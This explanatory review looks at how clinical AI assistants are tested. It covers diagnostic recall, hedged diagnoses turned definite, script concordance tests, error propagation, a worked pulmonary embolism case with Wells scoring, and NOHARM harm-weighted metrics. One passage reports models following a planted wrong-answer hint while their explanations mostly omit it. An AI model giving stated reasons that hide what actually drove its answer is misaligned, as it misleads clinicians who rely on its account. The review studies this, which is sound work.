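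These percentages are inconsistent with the paper's overall results. Recall for all supported diagnoses has to lie between the explicit and implicit figures, so no untrained model should exceed 65%, but overall recall was 77% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Claude Opus 4.8. The clinician's overall recall, 68%, was also higher than both of the clinician's separate figures. The explicit and implicit figures were probably scored with a stricter rule for matching the wording of diagnoses. Such a rule would favour the trained model, which had learned the hospital's diagnosis titles, and that model's overall recall of 54% was lower than both of its separate figures. The 9% to 31% range therefore probably understates how many implicit diagnoses the general models found. Their gap between explicit and implicit recall may still be real, since the clinician didn't show one.

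The results for six dangerous conditions, including pulmonary embolism, show that a model can become too reluctant to infer. The clinician caught 78% of the conditions, and 44% of the clinician's warnings matched a recorded diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 85%, but only about a quarter of its warnings matched. The trained model caught only 54%, though 78% of its warnings matched. It had learned from final diagnoses, which Li, Guo and colleagues say rewards a model for not mentioning a danger that nobody has yet confirmed.

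Some of the unmatched warnings were justified. The hospital's list contained only the diagnoses it coded for billing, so a doctor who rightly suspected an embolism and then ruled it out would also have scored an error. The researchers suggest letting systems mark a diagnosis as suspected, pending confirmation. An assistant could then raise the embolism before the scan without stating it as fact, provided that any summary of the answer keeps the word "suspected".

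### When "possible" becomes "definite"

AI summaries often lose the uncertainty expressed in clinical documents. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models in June on 1,200 hospital documents with 9,184 conditions that the writers had hedged, ruled out or marked for investigation. The five levels of certainty were absent, probable, possible, undetermined and to be checked. Each model wrote a handover summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. A second run used a prompt with instructions to preserve uncertain statements and add no new interpretations.

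The table covers only conditions that the models kept in their text:

| Model and task | Same certainty: basic prompt | Same certainty: prompt with warning | Stated as definite: basic prompt | Stated as definite: prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
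| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |

With the basic prompt, every model kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and most errors turned hedged statements into definite ones. Added hedging accounted for only 1% to 2%. The versions written for patients were worse, and patients are the readers least able to check the source.

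The models could usually recognise uncertainty when asked about it. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right level of certainty for 78% of 500 sample statements, doing best on "absent" and worst on "possible". Du and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what a model prioritises when it shortens or simplifies text. The improvement from adding a single instruction supports this.

The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers searched for hedges using a fixed list of phrases, so they may have missed doubt that a model expressed in other words. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of the extracted pairs correct. The scale had no level for "definitely present", so the study can't show how often models weaken a firm diagnosis. The models were also small or older. Still, a grader who checks only whether an answer mentions the diagnosis will miss a change from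 "possible embolism" to "embolism", because both name the same diagnosis.

An assistant can also overstate a diagnosis when the record contains no hedge for it to copy. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) tested whether models could recognise that a patient's note did not meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, did so with 45% to 65% accuracy. A smaller model trained for the task reached 80% to 90%, so it seems developers can teach this skill.

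Asking an assistant the same question several times is a poor substitute for checking the evidence. An assistant that answers "definite" all ten times may be repeating the same mistake. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) used the agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence, and found that the models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure.

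### Whether the assistant changes its mind

To test whether an assistant keeps a conclusion despite contrary evidence, the tester can show it the worked case and then add a scan with no clot in the lung arteries. Embolism should fall well down the list, though the swollen calf would still need an explanation. It is harder to decide how far each new finding should move a diagnosis, because good doctors disagree about this.

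Medical schools have long used script concordance tests for this. Each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis, and adds a finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on how closely the candidate's ratings agree with those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, *Script Concordance Tests*, 2008).

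Suppose the proposed diagnosis is pulmonary embolism and the new finding is a swollen calf. Six of ten experts choose +2, three choose +1 and one chooses 0. In the usual scoring, the most popular answer earns one point, and each other answer earns its number of votes divided by the top answer's votes. A candidate would get 1 point for +2, 0.5 for +1, 0.17 for 0, and nothing for a negative rating. The score measures agreement with experts, who could all be wrong, but it gives credit for reasonable differences.

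*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 preprint by McCoy and colleagues, used 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored highest of four models, at 63.6%. The models often matched medical students but not senior residents or attending physicians. The later published version compared ten models, which, according to Jiang and colleagues, chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely chose 0. Du and colleagues found the same tendency to overstate, but here it appears in how the models respond to new evidence.

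*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to real emergency patients. The version updated in May 2026 has 194 cases with 787 questions. Findings arrive in stages, and the model has to rate and rank several competing diagnoses. Two physicians rated each step, and another settled their disagreements. The two gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so exact agreement would be an unfair standard for a model. The researchers instead used a weighted kappa, which penalises a model more for moving in the wrong direction than for choosing +1 instead of +2.

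o4-mini scored highest at 0.69, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.66. On the final ranking of diagnoses, the highest correlation between a model and the physicians' consensus was 0.63, compared with 0.77 between the two physicians. GPT-5.2 did about as well without extra reasoning time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the diagnoses better without it.

Not all the models overreacted in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning made 737 ratings other than 0, while GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning made only 323. A tester should therefore count ratings that are too weak as well as ratings that are too strong.

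A correct final diagnosis can also hide earlier errors. In one published case, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning reached the right diagnosis after moving some of its earlier ratings in the wrong direction. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that such errors build up as evidence accumulates. But seven of the eight models named the right diagnosis more often when they received the evidence in stages than when they received it all at once. This makes that explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out, because the two prompts also differed in other ways.

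When the models were also given the physicians' reasons for each rating, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning improved from 70% to 88% on the final diagnosis. The reasons contained no new facts about the patient, but they showed which findings mattered, and working that out is a large part of the task.

Another way to test how models use evidence is to compare different patients. In August, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 mostly older models on pairs of patients from intensive care records in *SUP-MIMIC*. In some pairs, the patients look alike but only one has the disease. In others, both have the disease but look very different. They call this a test of "contradictory evidence", but the contradiction is between patients, not within one record. The model answers yes or no for each patient, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

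In the pairs of similar patients, GPT-4o was right for 68% of patients but only 37% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B was right for 58% of patients and 20% of pairs. Some of this gap is unavoidable, as with Adewuyi and colleagues' pairs, because a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Llama identified the disease in 36% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 80% of those who didn't, so it would have got about 29% of pairs right (0.36 × 0.80) if its two answers in each pair were independent. The actual 20% suggests that it tended to give similar patients the same answer and missed the finding that separated them.

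When both patients had the disease, no model was right more than 53% of the time. The models were much more likely to wrongly answer "absent" than to wrongly answer "present". Yu and colleagues reasonably see a risk of missed diagnoses in this, but the test did not let the models answer "cannot tell". It also used diagnoses coded for the intensive care stay, while the models saw only measurements from the first 24 hours. If some of the diagnoses depended on later results, as 30% did in EarlyDx, "absent" may have been the closest available answer to "not yet supported".

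Yu and colleagues attributed 34% of the wrong answers to a failure to combine several clues. In another 20%, the model mentioned an important measurement in its explanation but ignored it in its decision. A grader who read only the explanation would have given the model credit for using that measurement.

### Whether the stated reason drove the answer

A doctor who reads "embolism, because one calf is swollen" will assume that the swelling influenced the diagnosis. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the steps stated in an explanation actually contribute to the answer, and that the explanation disclose every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. A medical explanation could sound sensible and still omit that the model relied on an irrelevant pattern.

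The first check is whether the explanation fits the record. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on 87 clinical text tasks. Eighty-two of the models scored lower on average when asked for reasoning. The loss was small for the best models, at 1.6 points out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

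They then had OpenAI's o3 look for errors in four models' written reasoning on three difficult tasks that used hospital records:

| Model | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| Me-LLaMA-70B | 27.5% | 87.8% |

A clinician who reviewed 200 examples agreed with at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged. This is good evidence that the flagged errors were real, but it doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. Fox and colleagues found that model graders are particularly bad at noticing omissions, so the low omission rates are less trustworthy than the rates of unsupported statements. All four models are now old.

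The clinician also found that models treated past conditions as current. A claim-by-claim check could link "the patient has pneumonia" to a pneumonia diagnosis from five years ago, so the tester also has to compare dates.

Even when every statement in an explanation is true, the model may have reached its answer another way. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in March with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that each reason relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

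As with the operation and the calf, one finding can be enough to keep the answer the same when another is removed, so it would be wrong to conclude that 90% of the reasons were false. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one finding at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons mattered.

The researchers also doubt the explanations because removing a quotation corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had answered only eight of the 100 questions wrongly, so its correction rate is based on very few cases. For each model, the removals spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected, lowering overall accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

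Their experiment with hints is much more persuasive. They added a line to the question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but followed it about as often as the other two.

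Real records contain hints too. A referral letter for the patient in the worked case might be headed "COPD flare-up". The tester can run the case with and without that heading, keeping every finding the same. If the heading moves the flare-up to first place, but the assistant cites only the breathlessness and low oxygen, its explanation to the doctor leaves out the real reason for its choice.

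## Tracing an error from the record to the advice

An assistant can get a finding or a ranking wrong and still give safe advice. In the worked case, a doctor who orders the CT scan will find the clot even if the assistant listed a COPD flare-up first. To tell which errors change the advice, a tester needs a rule that connects the findings to the next step, and doctors already have one for suspected pulmonary embolism.

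### The Wells score for the worked case

The Wells score adds up points for features that make an embolism more likely. The version in NICE's *Venous thromboembolic diseases* (2020), a guideline for England's health service that NICE last updated in 2023, has seven items:

| Item | Points | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in the leg (at least swelling, and pain on pressing the deep veins) | 3 | 3 |
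| Other diagnoses less likely than embolism | 3 | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Surgery in the past four weeks, or more than three days of immobility | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Previous clot in the leg or lungs | 1.5 | Not recorded |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 |
| Cancer, if recently treated or palliative | 1 | Not recorded |

The total is 9. Above 4 points, NICE recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries, immediately if possible. At 4 or below, it recommends a blood test first. The American guideline by Creager (2026) includes the same items, points and cut-off.

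Here is how the assistant's errors would change the score:

| Error | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Scan |
| Ranks the COPD flare-up first | 6 | Scan |
| Misses the operation and the calf, but still ranks embolism first | 4.5 | Scan |
| Misses the operation and ranks the flare-up first | 4.5 | Scan |
| Misses the calf and ranks the flare-up first | 3 | Blood test |
| Misses both findings and ranks the flare-up first | 1.5 | Blood test |

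The patient's score is high enough that neither a ranking error nor the two missed findings would change the result alone, but together they would. They will often occur together, because an assistant that misses the operation and the calf finding has little basis for ranking embolism first. Missing those findings therefore removes 4.5 points directly and probably another 3 through the ranking.

The Wells score isn't an independent check on the assistant's diagnosis, because the ranking is worth 3 points. An assistant that wrongly favours COPD will also calculate a lower score, which will seem to confirm its choice. According to *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic performances of four clinical probability models*, a study of embolism scores in sub-Saharan Africa, the subjectivity of the ranking may also make different users' scores less consistent.

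The score also depends on how the Wells item on alternative diagnoses is worded. In *Combining lung ultrasound and Wells score for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, a study of intensive care patients with COVID-19, the item gives 3 points even if embolism is only "equally likely", whereas NICE's wording gives no points for a tie. If an assistant misses the calf findings and judges embolism and COPD equally likely, the patient scores 6 under the study's wording and 3 under NICE's.

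A simplified version, used in *Comparison of VTE risk scores in guidelines for VTE diagnosis*, gives one point per item and counts a clot as likely at 2 points or more. The worked case scores 4 with no errors, 3 with the ranking error, 2 with both findings missing and 1 with all three errors. If the assistant misses only the calf finding and ranks the flare-up first, the case still scores 2, which is enough for a scan, whereas its score of 3 on the standard version is too low for one. A tester should therefore decide in advance which version to use.

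An unsupported inference can also keep the patient from getting an immediate scan, but only in combination with other errors. Suppose the patient did have a clot ten years ago, and the assistant writes "no history of blood clots". If everything else is right, the score is 9 instead of 10.5, and the patient still gets the scan. If the assistant has also missed the calf finding and ranked the flare-up first, the score is 3 instead of 4.5, and the patient gets a blood test instead.

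Errors can also raise the score. The patient with no operation, normal calves and green sputum has a COPD flare-up. With a heart rate of 112, the correct score is 1.5. An assistant that wrongly ranks embolism first raises it to 4.5 and sends the patient straight for a scan. The ranking error changes the score by 3 points in both patients, but it changes the next step only when the correct score is close enough to the cut-off.

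Testers who use such scores also have to check their own arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found errors in the reference answers of MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin when it extracted the patient's values. In another, the code counted part of a coma score twice.

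### What later tests could still catch

The blood test measures D-dimer, a fragment that the body releases as it breaks down a clot. If the result is positive, NICE recommends the scan. Most patients with an embolism have a raised D-dimer, and recent surgery raises it too, so the test would probably catch the clot in the worked case even with a score of 1.5 points. If the result will take more than four hours, NICE recommends offering a blood thinner in the meantime, so treatment would start before anyone had noticed the error.

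But NICE tells doctors to calculate the score only if they suspect an embolism. An assistant that answers "COPD flare-up, pneumonia, heart failure" gives the doctor no reason to order a D-dimer test. One that lists embolism second takes the same 3 points off the score but at least raises the possibility.

The errors can also make the blood test less sensitive. Under the YEARS method, which Creager describes as useful for deciding who can avoid a scan, the usual D-dimer limit is 1,000 micrograms per litre. It falls to 500 if the patient has signs of a leg clot or is coughing up blood, or if embolism is the most likely diagnosis. The limit for the worked case should be 500. If the assistant only misses the calf signs or only ranks embolism too low, the limit stays at 500 because the other criterion still applies. If it makes both errors, the limit rises to 1,000, and a patient with a D-dimer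 of 800 doesn't get a scan.

An alternative is to multiply the patient's age by 10, which gives a limit of 680 at age 68. A result of 800 would then lead to a scan despite both errors. Creager reports that in one study of 3,346 patients, only 0.3% of those over 50 who avoided a scan because of the age adjustment had a clot within three months. Those patients had a low or intermediate probability of embolism, so it would be wrong to assume the same safety for a patient who scores 1.5 only because the assistant missed the operation and the calf finding.

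When a patient has signs of clots in both the leg and the lungs, NICE lets doctors start by investigating either. A doctor who reads "COPD flare-up; one calf swollen and tender" might therefore order an ultrasound of the leg, find a clot there and start a blood thinner. An essential finding that reaches the doctor can protect the patient even when the assistant ranks the diagnoses wrongly.

### Replacing one step at a time

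The Wells score predicts which errors should change the advice. To find out which errors actually do, the tester can correct the assistant's steps in order and repeat the request for a plan:

| What the assistant works from | If the plan becomes correct here |
|---|---|
| Its own findings and its own diagnosis | There is no faulty plan to trace |
| The correct findings, from which it makes a new diagnosis | Its findings were at fault |
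| The correct findings and the correct diagnosis | Its ranking was at fault |

If the plan is still wrong after both corrections, the fault lies in the planning.

The tester should run each version several times. Suppose the assistant recommends the scan in 4 of 20 runs with its own findings, 15 of 20 with the correct findings, and 19 of 20 with the correct diagnosis as well. Most of the improvement came from correcting the findings, so the developer should work on those before ranking. The tester should also grade how much harm each change in the plan could do, since omitting the scan is much worse than omitting a repeat blood count.

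A tidy list of findings may improve the advice whatever it contains, so the tester should give the assistant its own uncorrected findings in the same format. The tester should also run the test in reverse by removing the calf finding from a case the assistant gets right. The evidence that the error matters is much stronger if correcting it fixes the plan and introducing it makes the plan worse.

The tester should score more than the scan recommendation, because scoring only that would make the missed hip replacement appear harmless. An assistant that receives the correct diagnosis but not the correct findings may well recommend a CT scan, the standard test for embolism. But if the findings omit the hip replacement, it may also recommend a blood thinner without mentioning the risk of bleeding.

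The Wells score can also reveal a planning error that a ranking error would otherwise hide. Even if the assistant ranks COPD first, the correct findings give a score of 6, so it should still recommend the scan. If it recommends only treatment for COPD, correcting the ranking might fix the plan, but the assistant has also failed to act on a swollen calf and recent surgery.

This test is easiest with a system whose steps are separate programs, such as *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, April 2026). In MoBayes, a language model turns the patient's answers into structured findings, and a separate program uses a table of disease probabilities to update the likelihood of each diagnosis. A tester can replace either the findings or the probabilities without changing the other. With an ordinary chatbot, the tester can only put the correct findings in the prompt and hope that the model uses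 them. MoBayes stops at the diagnosis, so testing the plan would require another component.

### What happens when the earlier reasoning is correct

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, carried out part of this test in November. They divided US medical exam questions into stages, such as the patient's history, the examination and the laboratory results. At each stage, the model received the new findings along with physician-checked diagnoses and reasons from earlier stages, and had to name the conditions to suspect. The researchers then repeated the test with OpenAI's o3-mini, giving it its own earlier diagnoses instead. These are its F1 scores:

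| Stage | Physicians' earlier diagnoses | Model's own earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| All stages | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that errors propagate and that the model can't recover from them. It gave a wrong diagnosis in 275 of the 305 test problems and never recovered at a later stage.

The first row makes this conclusion much weaker. Before stage 1 the model has only the patient's main complaint, so there is no earlier diagnostic error to carry forward, yet its score still fell by 0.52. Something else must have lowered the scores, perhaps a difference in the prompts or the grading. Propagation may explain part of the larger falls at stages 2 and 3, but the experiment can't isolate it. When nearly every answer is wrong, few recoveries are likely even if the stages have no effect on one another.

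In a more informative experiment, they kept the physicians' reasoning in 75 problems but altered the most recent diagnosis. When they replaced it with an unrelated one, o3-mini's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.65. The largest drop, 0.05, came from making the diagnosis too specific. The model evidently overcame most of these errors, though correct reasoning from earlier stages may have helped.

A Qwen2.5-32B model trained on similar cases was less robust. It scored 0.63 with an unrelated diagnosis but only 0.15 with one that was too broad. Training a model to build on earlier diagnoses may therefore make it more vulnerable to vague ones.

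Given the physicians' diagnoses, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.53, well below o3-mini. Its recall was 0.65, not far below o3-mini's 0.71, but its precision was only 0.44, against 0.72 for o3-mini. The scoring counted a diagnosis as wrong if it was more specific than the evidence allowed, such as "COPD" where the key had "respiratory disorder". A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model would give bad advice, which the test did not measure.

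New evidence doesn't always lead a model to correct an early mistake. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with a lung inflammation caused by smoking. Early scans and cell samples suggested cancer. The model still diagnosed cancer after the abnormal area had shrunk and a biopsy had suggested a different diagnosis. This is one example from a set of failures, so it can't show how often models make this mistake.

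### An error that one model leaves for the next

When an assistant writes a mistake in the record, another assistant can later treat it as evidence. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested this with a sample of 300 hospital admissions. They made two versions of each record, identical except that one contained an extra, unconfirmed diagnosis. A model then summarised both.

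Gemma-4-26B repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The difference was not statistically significant. For five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for diagnoses that commonly accompany the main illness and from 2.5% to 23.9% for those that do not. The models therefore left out most of the planted diagnoses, and they nearly always described the ones they repeated as "possible", as the record did.

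Even a "possible" diagnosis can affect care. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician rated five of the seven as likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change treatment. In the worked case, a planted "possible heart failure" could lower the Wells score by 3 points if the doctor judged it as likely as embolism. A doctor can introduce the same error by typing a mistaken diagnosis into the question.

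This is better evidence of propagation than the fall in o3-mini's scores, because Liu and colleagues changed only one thing in each record. However, the clinician reviewed a small sample, and the researchers used models they could run on their own computers, not the strongest available. The planted diagnoses also had no detectable effect on standard measures of summary quality, so a tester relying on those measures would have missed the problem.

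### Why average scores can't show propagation

Zhao and colleagues scored each stage of reasoning separately in their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, published in November 2026. These are the results for the 365 cases with laboratory reports, across ten models including GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi-K3 and OpenEvidence:

| Stage | Mean score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
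| Calculating | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Matching evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Applying evidence | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommending | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |

The grader judged each item independently, so a model could earn points for a recommendation after getting the calculation wrong. The table therefore doesn't show whether small early errors grow into bad recommendations. Every model also scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which would be surprising if success at one stage depended on success at the one before.

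The matching score is low partly because the items required the model to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could lose those points and still reach the right conclusion.

A simplified calculation suggests that missed information can't explain most of the poor recommendations. Suppose each of 100 cases had one item per stage, and the models identified the information in 77 cases and made the right recommendation in 16. They would have failed to make the right recommendation in 84 cases but missed the information in only 23, so they would have identified the information in at least 61 of the failures. The real cases had several items of different weights, so 61 isn't an estimate of the true number.

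To look for errors that carry through to the advice, Zhao and colleagues would need to compare the model's recommendations in cases where it identified the information with its recommendations in cases where it didn't. Even a large difference could arise because some cases are harder at every stage. Only replacing the faulty step with a correct one, and checking whether the advice improves, would settle whether that step caused the bad advice.

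### Faulty reasoning and bad advice in cancer care

The same problem affects a study that did link reasoning errors to advice. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 questions about 24 notes on patients with prostate cancer, after removing the doctors' own assessments and plans. Of its 822 answers, 23.1% contained an error of some kind and 19.7% contained a reasoning error.

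Clinicians then rated 487 of the answers that recommended care. Answers with reasoning errors were more likely to conflict with US cancer guidelines and received lower ratings for their likely effect on the patient. The potentially harmful answers often involved fixating on one piece of information, looking only for support for a conclusion, or ignoring relevant information.

This is a reason to examine a model's reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the errors caused the bad advice. GPT-4 may have made more errors in both its reasoning and its advice on difficult questions. The reviewers who labelled the reasoning also saw the recommendation, so a bad one could have made them more likely to find fault with the reasoning. Kenaston and colleagues did not test whether correcting the reasoning improved the advice. GPT-4 is also a very old model, and its error rate is no guide to current models'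 error rates.

Newer models also make mistakes in cancer care, but the type of mistake depends on the task. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (October 2026) tested eight models. When planning initial tests, they left out 33.4% of the required decisions on average and got only 0.3% wrong. When working out how far the cancer had spread (its stage), they left out 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong, though GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 got 29.4% and 27.9% wrong. Since a cancer's stage often determines its treatment, these errors could easily lead to bad advice. A tester could check whether a staging error caused bad advice by giving the model the correct stage and asking for the treatment plan again.

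## Scoring errors by the harm they could do

Suppose experts list three things an assistant should recommend for the worked case: the urgent CT scan, carefully given oxygen and a follow-up appointment. They agree that it should not recommend antibiotics, because nothing in the record suggests an infection. One assistant recommends the scan, the oxygen and the antibiotics. Another recommends the oxygen, the appointment and the antibiotics. Both have 67% recall and 67% precision, but the second plan omits the scan, so a patient whose doctor follows it could die of the clot.

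Testers can tell these two assistants apart only if they decide in advance how much harm each error could do. NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from Stanford specialist consultations, is the most detailed attempt to do this.

### How NOHARM rates an action

The 100 original cases are split equally among ten specialties. To make the 1,000 variants, specialists picked changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that alter how a case looks but not what the doctor should do. Every model did worse on the variants.

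To list the possible actions, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on every case. This produced 17,278 suggestions, which they merged into 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit to the patient outweighs its expected harm:

| Rating | What the assistant should do | Type of error if it doesn't | Potential harm |
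|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recommend the action | Omission | Severe |
| 8 | Recommend the action | Omission | Moderate |
| 7 | Recommend the action | Omission | Mild |
| 4–6 | Either | None | None |
| 3 | Not recommend the action | Commission | Mild |
| 2 | Not recommend the action | Commission | Moderate |
| 1 | Not recommend the action | Commission | Severe |

A severe rating must be unanimous, so leaving out the CT scan is a severe omission if the physicians rate it 9, 9 and 9, but a moderate one if they rate it 9, 9 and 8.

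Wu and colleagues report that the physicians' ratings were concordant for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they counted ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as concordant with each other, even though these range from mild to severe expected harm. The figure is good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how dangerous an error would be. The researchers accept that judgements of severe harm are noisy.

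In one published case, a 68-year-old with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer as their example of a weaker one. It also identified the reaction as severe, but advised going ahead with a slower infusion after giving drugs to dampen the reaction.

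### The severity-weighted F1 score

NOHARM's main score is an F1 score in which a mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24. Suppose all three physicians rate the scan 9, the oxygen 8, the appointment 7 and the antibiotics 3. The two assistants would then score:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and weights | Scan (24), oxygen (8), antibiotics (1) | Oxygen (8), appointment (1), antibiotics (1) |
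| Weighted recall | 32 ÷ 33 = 97% | 9 ÷ 33 = 27% |
| Weighted precision | 32 ÷ 33 = 97% | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Weighted F1 | 97% | 42% |

An assistant gets half credit for a partly correct action, such as the right drug at the wrong dose. If the grader gave the first assistant only half credit for the scan because it didn't say the scan was urgent, its recall would fall to 61%.

Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes to the weights barely affected the ranking of the models, so the weights don't mean that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the two assistants would score 86% and 55%, in the same order but with a much smaller gap.

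A language model grades each answer by picking out the actions in it and matching them to the list, and another model checks the matches. On 1,410 judgements, the grader's average kappa with three physicians was 0.80, while the physicians' kappa with one another was 0.78.

The grader counts only recommendations that match something on the list. A dangerous suggestion that neither the eight models nor the physicians had made would therefore not lower the score, which could make errors of commission look rarer than they are.

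### What the NOHARM results mean

In the main tests, from May and June 2026, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Wu and colleagues included some earlier models, so the upper figure may not be for a current model. AMBOSS AI had the lowest rate, according to its developer, AMBOSS.

For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary assistant that recommends nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Such an assistant makes only errors of omission, so a severe omission was possible only in those cases. The best system could have made a severe omission in at most about 8% of these cases (2.9 ÷ 37), and the worst system in up to 66%. An average over all cases understates the risk to the patients who most need the right advice.

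Every model did better than doing nothing, but that is a very weak test, because a real patient's doctor would do something. Doctors' own plans are a fairer comparison. In a randomised study by the same team, generalist doctors wrote better plans with an AI assistant than without one.

Wu and colleagues give several reasons not to read the large share of omissions, more than 80% of the severe errors, as proof that the models overlooked vital treatment that often:

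- The grader often counts an action as omitted if the answer implies it but doesn't state it. An assistant that writes "needs a CT scan within the hour" might lose points for not adding "send the patient to the emergency department".
- Many of the omissions concerned advice to the patient and follow-up, which models and generalist doctors may not see as their job, even when the instructions ask for it. General-purpose models did better when the prompt encouraged a complete answer, so some omissions probably came from brevity.
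- The rates describe potential harm. An omission would reach the patient only if the doctor treated the answer as a complete plan and added nothing to it.

The researchers checked whether advice to patients was distorting the results by leaving out one category of action at a time. The ranking of the models hardly changed. This makes comparisons between the models more trustworthy, but the 24.6% could still be too high or too low. Requiring all three physicians to agree should also keep most trivial omissions out of the severe group.

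The cases came from outpatient consultations, where the problems are usually puzzling but not urgent. An assistant's rate of severe errors could be quite different in an emergency department, where patients like the one in the worked case arrive. Developers can submit their own assistants for testing. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* estimates that a full run of a large model costs about $125 to $400.

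### When every critical item has the same weight

Ismail and colleagues weighted 184 checklist items rather than possible actions. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met only 32.4% to 41.7% of the critical items, largely because of the case of the pregnant patient with asthma. The share of critical items that all three models missed was 51% across all five cases, but 31% (22 of 70) without that case.

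Some of the missed items could clearly have led to harm. One patient was admitted with heart failure and later developed poisoning from digoxin, a heart drug. A blood marker of strain on the heart had fallen from 1,240 to 680, evidence that excess fluid was no longer the problem, but all three models kept the admission diagnosis. Another patient had a ruptured aorta and needed a transfer to a hospital with a vascular surgeon. The models didn't make clear that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stopped on the way. A checklist that gives credit only for recommended actions would not catch that omission.

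The pregnant patient also had pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Labetalol is a standard treatment, but it can narrow the airways. To earn credit on the critical item, the models had to call the asthma a relative contraindication, meaning a reason to weigh the drug's benefit against its risk. All three instead said that the patient should not have the drug, and earned no credit. Recommending labetalol without mentioning the asthma would also have earned none, although that mistake seems considerably more dangerous. Rating each possible action, as Wu and colleagues did, would score the two mistakes differently.

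Testers can also subtract points for harmful statements. HealthBench, a test of health conversations, does this with negative weights, as Jiang and colleagues describe. Zhao and colleagues set the weights in their benchmark by both clinical importance and the potential harm of an error. With any of these methods, testers should still read the most heavily weighted failures, because a missed item may reflect dangerous advice or only overcautious wording.

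### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

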